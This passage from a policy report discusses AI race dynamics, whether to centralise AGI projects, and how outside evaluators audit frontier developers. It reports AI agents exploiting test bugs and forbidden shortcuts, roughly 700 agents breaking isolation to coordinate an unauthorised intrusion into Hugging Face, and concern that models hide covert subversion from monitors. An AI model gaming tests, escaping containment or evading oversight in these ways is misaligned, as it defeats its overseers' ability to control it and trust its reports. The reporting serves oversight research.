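In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose that one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/µ. But it wins with probability 1/n, and its AI would then be more dangerous by ε, so it also loses ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

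s = µ/(en)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). More teams make it worse because a team pays for its own recklessness only if it wins, and in a crowded race it probably won't.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, the three sets of formulas give these chances of disaster:

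| Teams | Enmity e | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams lowers the risk of disaster whenever there is any. Less obviously, knowing their own or each other's capabilities raises the risk. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that can see a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead. Adding teams also raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case, a larger field makes it less likely that a weak, reckless team wins. For example, when the importance of skill relative to corner-cutting (µ) is 5 and enmity (e) is 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster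 from 3% to 1.3%.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model has a single prize and only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas in 2026 developers overtook one another every few months and all of them had customers. Anthropic also postponed training, and OpenAI halted a release, while rivals were close behind. The result about knowledge concerns what rivals know about one another's capability, and the model contains no auditor, customer or regulator who could do anything about a team that cuts corners. The result is therefore not an argument against telling outsiders about safety failures.

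### One project or several

The most ambitious proposals would merge the leading developers into one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do almost all mental work at least as well as people. This could involve nationalising the companies, but would not have to.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the most careful comparison of one project with several. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how societies can prepare for very capable AI. The paper concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging Western projects is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. It also argues that nobody should be confident that a merger would be good.

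A merger would end the race among Western companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. Forethought argues that the gain may be small, because regulation can restrain separate companies and competition has some benefits. Rivals look for faults in one another's systems, and some publish safety research to appear more responsible.

Pooling all Western chips might give the United States a longer lead over China, and so more time to pause at a dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a US government that had justified its merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to slow down. The race model shows how greater enmity could cancel the benefit of having fewer teams. When teams know nothing of one another's capability, only the product of enmity and the number of teams matters. Three American teams and one Chinese team with an enmity of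 0.5 give a product of 2. One American project and one Chinese project with an enmity of 1 give the same product, so the merger would have achieved nothing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject a common argument for racing, which treats two countries as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. On this view, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. In their example, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. They object that these numbers leave out dangers that fall on the winner too, such as losing control of the AI or provoking a preventive war. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. Racing might still make sense against a rival that is certain to race, but each country's behaviour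 influences the other's. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (October 2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme could prompt China to start racing.

Security is a better argument for centralising. If each of five projects has an independent 10% chance of losing its weights to a thief, there is a 41% chance that at least one does. With a single project, a theft would be less likely even if stronger attacks tripled its risk to 30%. But the five risks are unlikely to be independent, since one spy agency might get into all five projects through the same flaw. A thief who robbed the merged project would also take everyone's best work at once. Forethought adds that the government could help several companies protect themselves, and that a very large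 project might have more staff and buildings to guard than the separate companies had. It expects a merger to be more useful against ordinary thieves than against China, which would have the skill and an even stronger motive to break in.

Competitors also check one another. They have the expertise to notice if a rival has secretly trained its model to serve a few people, and a commercial reason to sell their best systems widely instead of keeping them to themselves. A single project would lack both checks and would probably work more closely with the White House. Its founders could make up for some of this, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But later leaders could cancel that policy much more easily than a company can escape its competitors.

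In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make a US government AGI project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should run one. She proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority over decisions such as training a new model or giving an AI system wider permissions. A team separate from the managers would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Staff who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue their case anonymously. For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, an American intelligence system that cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year.

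These features would put several independent judgements back into one organisation. Whether they stayed independent would depend on who appointed and paid the board, and Madison would not have wanted the project's director to control either. The project would also remain a single point of failure. If its board wrongly believed a training method was safe, no other Western project would be using a different one.

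Her proposal to let technical staff, as well as leaders, trigger an emergency pause would give many people a veto. If 200 engineers could each stop the project, and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given year, there would be an 87% chance of at least one needless stop that year. That is tolerable if a pause lasts two days and ends with a review, but not if restarting takes an act of Congress.

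### A project that several countries share

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours a different kind of merger, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which many countries jointly owned communications satellites. Nine founding countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would ban all frontier training outside the project. The monopoly would let them slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that several democracies should run the project, and only for a fixed period, because the first AGI project might grow into something like a world government, which no single country should control.

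The voting rules would not spread power far. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, and so could any four founders acting together.

The leaders of all nine founding countries would also have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. If any one of them could use the switches alone, and each had a 10% chance of doing so by mistake, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be 61%. The note also mentions a variant in which each country could destroy only its own share of the chips, so the project would keep the rest of its computing power if one government made a mistake.

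The note's author has become more hesitant since writing it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to produce AI that does what people intend. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this work as closer to work in progress than finished research.

### One international body or many

Governments that want only to regulate AI together face a similar choice. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for lessons in the history of treaties and international organisations.

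"Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised? Design Lessons from History" found that a central body has more political power. The World Trade Organization (WTO) became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental policy has no such central body, and its treaties have sometimes worked against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to agree on an amendment that corrected this.

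Taking part in one body also costs less than taking part in many. Hundreds of environmental agreements each have their own meetings and reports, and poor countries and charities cannot afford to attend them all. If the same happened with AI, companies would attend more often than their critics.

However, central bodies are slow to build and hard to change. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. Talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to produce a 38% cut among 125 parties. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Central bodies can also fail to adapt. The International Labour Organization, for example, struggled to reform its procedures in the 1990s. Companies may also find it easier to capture one body than ten. The World Health Organization faced accusations of undue corporate influence during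 the 2009 flu pandemic. But Cihon and colleagues point out that rich lobbies can send people to meetings of all ten bodies, which small organisations cannot do.

Strict rules tend to drive away the countries that matter most. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left. Splitting the rules into smaller agreements avoids this problem, because a powerful country can sign some and refuse others.

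Cihon and colleagues could not say in general whether having several forums to choose from helps. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and finally to the WTO, despite protests from poorer ones. But campaigners against landmines left a stalled forum and obtained a ban, the Ottawa Treaty, in a new one. Separate bodies can also learn to coordinate, as Ostrom's nested enterprises do. Many uncoordinated trade agreements merged into the WTO, though this took decades.

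Their cases do not isolate the effect of centralisation, because the later tariff talks also had more than six times as many parties as the first and a much wider agenda. The WTO is also less centralised than it looks, because it normally acts by consensus. If each of 125 members had an independent 1% chance of wrongly blocking a good proposal, the proposal would fail 72% of the time. In December 2019 the WTO's appeals body stopped hearing new cases because the United States had refused to approve new judges. A single forum in which everyone has a veto is as slow as a large organisation and as weak as a fragmented one. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. They advise watching whether the existing bodies conflict, coordinate and fill gaps before replacing them.

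### Which decisions to centralise

The unilateralist's curse is a reason to decide jointly when any one actor can act alone, the harm would reach everyone, and nobody could undo it. Publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities meets these conditions. Offering the same model over the internet meets them less well, because the developer can switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable within hours. Even for decisions about publishing weights, a majority vote among several bodies with different methods would be better than a decision by one official.

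The race model gives a stronger case for a common minimum standard of safety than for a single developer. If a rule held every team at s = 1, each would keep its 1/n chance of winning, and the danger would disappear from the model without a merger. But every team would gain by secretly breaking the rule, so somebody has to be able to check that teams follow it. Armstrong and colleagues mention such agreements, mergers and efforts to build trust.

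The calculation about vetoes supports having few approvers for decisions that are local and easy to reverse. Suppose that Tern, the invented X-ray model, is unsuitable for all forty hospitals, and that each hospital has an independent 5% chance of adopting it by mistake. There is an 87% chance that at least one hospital adopts it, but on average only two do, and the harm is limited to their patients. A national body that decided for all forty with the same error rate would also cause two mistaken adoptions on average, but it would have a 5% chance of getting all forty wrong at once, which would leave no hospital without Tern for comparison.

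Many AI systems call for both central and distributed decisions. In *The New AI Policy Frontier*, Leicht advises people who want to distribute control over AI to separate its ordinary economic uses from its national security uses, because governments will not give up control of the security uses. However, he suspects that the best systems for both will be much the same. If so, control has to be divided by decision instead of by model. A national or international body could decide who may hold the weights of a model that finds flaws in software, and each hospital could still decide whether to give the model access to its records.

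## What auditors of AI companies do and what they are allowed to see

A common safety standard restrains competing developers only if an outsider can check whether each one meets it. An auditor needs a company's cooperation to see how it trains its models and uses them internally, so the company can control what the auditor sees and publishes. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave up some of this control, Anthropic more than OpenAI.

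### An audit from start to finish

When a developer claims that its model refuses to help anyone break into a computer network, the auditor and the developer first turn this into a claim that evidence could disprove, such as "the model refuses at least 99.9% of these requests". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building audits around claims of this kind. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, is now examining four such claims at OpenAI about subversion, meaning a model's covert attempts to work against its developers. The claims, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are that training did not encourage subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, no model has attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A single documented attempt would disprove the third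 claim, but the fourth is much harder to test because an undetected attempt leaves little to find.

A developer could pass such an audit by claiming very little, so the standard it is audited against also matters. Brundage and colleagues propose basing that standard on the company's own safety policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

The two sides then agree on the scope of the audit, meaning the systems, risks and parts of the company that the auditor will examine. Brundage and colleagues list four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. They warn against judging a whole company by one component tested on its own. For example, a filter might block every dangerous request from the public while the company's engineers use the same model without it.

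*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: how deeply evaluators can examine the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access shows some of the model's internal calculations. White-box access shows all of them and lets the evaluator retrain the model. Evaluators get anywhere from no time to more than 20 working days before release. Apollo and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it.

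If the model refuses all of the first 1,000 test requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To support the claim that the model refuses 99.9% of such requests, the auditor would need about 3,000 refusals in a row. Even then, the result would hold only for requests like those in the test, and a real attacker may try something different.

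More complicated tests also depend on the auditor's judgement. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. It calls this the model's "time horizon". In METR's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs or using forbidden shortcuts. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

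METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly, since OpenAI's monitoring had caught much of it. A later model with a cleaner record might be better behaved, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR said that tests of a finished model cannot show which is true, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Auditors can learn things from interviews that nobody wrote down. An engineer at the imaginary developer, for example, might mention that the filter was off for a week in May, which no test in June would reveal. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions and conversations with key employees.

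The company then reads a draft and corrects factual errors, which also gives it a chance to press for softer conclusions. Auditors can guard against this by showing readers what changed. When Anthropic planned to revise part of a risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, and listed the differences.

Before an audit report is published, someone has to remove information that would help competitors or criminals. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the public could read a redacted report while the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators receive the full version.

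Finally, the auditor says when the conclusion expires. A change to the model, the software around it or the way people use it can make a finding misleading within days. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. Under that rule, the 99.9% figure would lapse the day the developer replaced its filter. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter.

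### How far an auditor relies on the company's word

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion even if one read the company's summary of its tests and the other reran them. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much an auditor took on trust.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides, so the auditor can speak mainly about one system | The best practice as of January 2026, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
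| AAL-2 | More non-public evidence and fewer of the company's statements, covering the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across all relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An auditor at AAL-1 has to assume that the company is broadly honest, while an AAL-4 conclusion should hold even if the company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues judge that neither the technology nor the organisations are ready for the two highest levels, and call for research and pilot projects.

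It is hard for an auditor to show that something does not exist. An auditor who receives a set of logs cannot tell from them whether the company withheld others. To rule out a secret model, the auditor would have to account for nearly all of the company's computing power. A developer with 100,000 H100 chips and records accurate to within 1% could hide 1,000 chips in the margin of error, enough to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in under ten months. The auditor would also need proof that the model it tested is the one running on the company's servers. Even if the right instruments were available, someone would have to operate them, and the developer would have to let outsiders monitor its most valuable equipment.

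Charnock and colleagues' separate scale of three access levels describes what an evaluator can see of a model, whereas the AALs describe how confident a reader can be in the findings. An evaluator who has white-box access to a model but cannot confirm that the company uses that model still has to trust the company's claim that it does.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because it arose much earlier in development.

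Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, investigated. They initially had two days on site and were invited back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

The METR report of 26 August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought they were trying more to understand how the test's scoring worked than to steal the answers.

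Three people splitting the 70,000 items between them and working eight hours a day for six days would have had about seven seconds to read each one. They instead delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have much worse judgement and are much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' analysis was often wrong or overconfident and often left out key details. He also said that investigators lack good methods for understanding what many AI agents are trying to do when they work together.

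These limits make METR's conclusion about the agents' motive less certain than its figures. A program can count the agents that took part, and a person can check the count, but a conclusion about what the agents wanted depends on interpreting their messages correctly, which is what the AI analysts were worst at. An auditor can estimate how often AI analysts go wrong by reading a random sample of the same messages, but if only a few of the 70,000 messages explain the attack, the sample will probably miss them.

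The investigation also covered only one incident. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet. The three visitors had only six days and could not have determined how typical the attack was. *Mother Jones* is right that this was hardly a complete study, and the investigators had said much the same themselves.

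### Who decides what the public reads

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. The contracts also treated the outputs of unreleased models, the testers' own work and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

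METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. The informal understanding was that the team would check for secrets and leave METR's conclusions alone, and METR reported that it had not changed its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR considered the arrangement an excellent step forward but told readers not to treat the review as robust formal oversight. Readers needed that warning because they cannot tell from an approved report whether the company blocked another one.

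Later that summer, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to test its system for monitoring AI agents. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, where they read internal code and documents on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but the researchers have not verified the fixes. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received the full 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose those redactions.

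In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. That fear is reasonable, but one person told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to how dangerous its model is. Another person said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks (CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

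On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced an agreement that met much of this proposal. Six METR employees received company computers, desks and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

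Anthropic cannot veto what this team publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what was removed.

Anthropic has three tiers of external evaluator, and METR is the only organisation in the top one. In the bottom tier, an evaluator carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. Anthropic says that an evaluator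 of frontier models needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. SecureBio does not yet have that freedom, but Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review.

A METR report three weeks later showed that a company without a veto can still remove important evidence. METR had spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, in a project that began before the October agreement and had different terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

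The public saw METR's conclusions but only part of the evidence for them. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, but much of what it knew about the causes was redacted. It added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

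Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger that METR was worried about. His argument is plausible, but a company that cared only about its lead would make it too, and readers cannot tell that motive from a concern for safety.

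METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company with the power to block publication might well have kept that disagreement from being published.

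### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. It said they would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needed. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

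Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, working on the four claims about subversion. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to check whether its models behave as intended. It hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, with deeper access. Goodfire, which studies the calculations inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

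Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

The table sets the terms of two of these agreements beside earlier arrangements at both companies.

| Arrangement | Access | Contact with staff | Right to publish | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
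| METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI | Two versions of the model and its raw reasoning, through an online interface | Written answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the text | OpenAI could block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information |
| METR and Redwood's summer pilot, OpenAI | Internal code and documents, on OpenAI's premises | Some technical staff | A broad summary only | OpenAI could redact, and the researchers could not independently disclose it |
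| METR's 11-week study, Anthropic | Internal data, including scores for unreleased models | Interviews with researchers | METR published its own conclusions | Any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right |
| METR's embedded team, Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, with three exceptions | Staff may share information much as they would with a colleague | Anthropic has no veto | Narrow categories fixed in advance, which METR may dispute publicly |
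| Apollo, OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Approved staff, and others once OpenAI is involved | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce, OpenAI | Selected models, behaviour tests and their results | Researchers whom OpenAI provides | No public results on internal-only models | Confidential information |

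Apollo is limited in how it can use what OpenAI's staff tell it. If an engineer says, for example, that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and from employees who are mistaken. It also gives OpenAI advance notice of what its staff have been saying, which may discourage staff from talking to Apollo.

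Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow. Only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, she said, and none could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. She values interviews because employees tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed saw the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, distinguished auditors with employee-level access from people "hired to do a specific job". Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which he regards as an evaluator's main job.

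OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects these relationships to deepen. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that they have a process for obtaining company statements about what they learn informally, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

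The critics are right that this is less than Altman promised. A short engagement with a fixed question can still produce good evidence on that question, and Apollo's work on subversion concerns one of the most serious risks. But assessors in such an engagement are less likely to find problems they were not asked about. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour and an analysis of internal incidents, with Hugging Face as its example. OpenAI acknowledges that the first phase is narrower than that survey.

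### The evaluators' own terms

Evaluators had set out their conditions before either company signed. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. They ask frontier developers to meet five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. Developers do not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
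2. Several organisations with different expertise take part, and they can say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the board. Redaction has a time limit and protects only critical interests, such as security and customers' data.
4. Companies cannot retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, whether by suing them or by leaving them without funds.
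5. Evaluators have the access of highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and can talk to relevant staff one to one.

Anthropic's agreement with METR nearly meets the fifth condition and meets much of the third. It does less well on the second because only one organisation has this access. OpenAI does better on the second, since four organisations work on different questions, but it falls well short of the fifth.

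Many signatories work for evaluators, which would gain influence and business if companies accepted these terms. Evaluators have also accepted weaker terms. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity, and two months later Transluce agreed not to make public its results on OpenAI's internal-only models. While access depends on the company's consent, an evaluator that insists on every condition may get none.

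The forum also has a standard, AEF-1, which the letter cites as one example of how to codify such conditions. Charnock and colleagues describe it as a set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the characteristics under examination. The access needed therefore depends on the question. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model refuses dangerous requests might need only an online connection to it, so a narrow assessment could meet this part of AEF-1 and still fall far short of the letter's fifth condition. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the early adopters, but the standard binds evaluators and cannot make developers grant access.

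Developers have reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues point out that even grey-box access can let an evaluator work out a model's size and architecture, and that someone who works with several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Attackers also target evaluators. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR access key and used up a substantial amount of computing credit. In May others probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that no sensitive information leaked, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

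GovAI argues that embedding can reduce this risk while giving evaluators more access, because they work on the company's machines and take less information away. OpenAI's summer pilot applied this approach strictly. Anthropic also relies on separation within METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

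Anthropic still withholds customers' data, legally privileged documents and the architecture of its models. The letter's signatories would accept the exception for customers' data. Withholding the architecture matters more for safety, because a model's design can affect how well anyone can monitor it. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. METR would therefore need permission from the company it was assessing to investigate a suspected danger in the architecture.

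## Who chooses and pays the auditor

The company under audit usually chooses its auditor and often pays it too. An auditor that wants to be hired again therefore has a reason to be lenient. The strength of that reason depends on a few quantities, and each proposed remedy works by changing at least one of them.

### When leniency pays

Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault and is deciding whether to report it. Let V be the profit it expects from keeping the client, and d the amount by which an honest report raises the chance of losing that client. If the auditor hides the fault, someone will find out with probability p. The auditor would then suffer a loss L, which includes business from other clients, any damages it has to pay and perhaps its licence. An auditor that cared only about money would hide the fault if

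dV > pL

In an invented example, an auditor makes $2 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the work for five years, so V is $10 million. An honest report would raise the chance of dismissal by 40 percentage points, which gives honesty an expected cost of $4 million. The auditor would lose $40 million if the hidden fault came to light, but the chance of that is 5%, so hiding it has an expected cost of $2 million and leniency is cheaper. Honesty would become cheaper if the chance of discovery rose above 10%, if the loss rose above $80 million, or if an honest report raised the chance of dismissal by less than 20 points.

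Defenders of private auditing usually rely on an argument about reputation. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) explains that auditors build a reputation across many clients, and that misconduct for one client puts all of it at risk. Langenbucher traces the classic statement of this view to a 1990 opinion by the American judge Frank Easterbrook, who thought that no accounting firm would rationally risk its name for the fees of a single bank.

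The argument is weaker for an auditor with few clients, and there are only a few frontier developers to audit. If the auditor in the example had one other client worth $10 million and could pay at most $5 million in damages, L would be $15 million. Hiding the fault would then pay unless the chance of discovery was above 27%.

Langenbucher lists other ways reputation can fail. Outsiders often cannot recognise a bad audit even afterwards, which keeps p low. Consulting work for the same client increases V. Some firms, or individuals inside them, may profit from a reputation for leniency because it attracts clients.

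### Enron, credit ratings and breast implants

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen's worldwide revenue was over $8 billion, so the firm as a whole had far more to lose than Enron's fees, but that risk did not keep it honest. The partner in charge of the account worked in Houston, where Enron was the office's most important client. When an Andersen accounting specialist objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained, and Andersen stopped him from advising on the account. Within a year of the bankruptcy, Andersen had given up auditing public companies.

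Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Many of those ratings could have been honest mistakes about house prices, but there is some evidence that fees influence ratings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the borrowers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

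In Europe, private certifiers called notified bodies check many products before sale, and manufacturers choose and pay them. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland visited the French company Poly Implant Prothèse eight times between 1998 and 2008, and announced every visit in advance. It did not inspect the company's business records or order tests of its breast implants, which the company was filling with cheap industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, although they had to act on evidence of a problem. TÜV had little chance of finding the fraud, so it may never have hidden anything. But a manufacturer choosing a certifier has no reason to pay for surprise visits. European law has since required surprise visits for medical devices of this kind at least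 every five years.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether different incentives make auditors more honest comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the state's pollution control board. On paper, the system had strong safeguards. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off anyone who filed a false report.

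Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking the measurements at all. In the model, the money they saved by skipping this work belongs on the left-hand side along with dV.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on a two-year experiment, starting in 2009. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to this kind of audit. They selected 233 at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. The reform had four parts:

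1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
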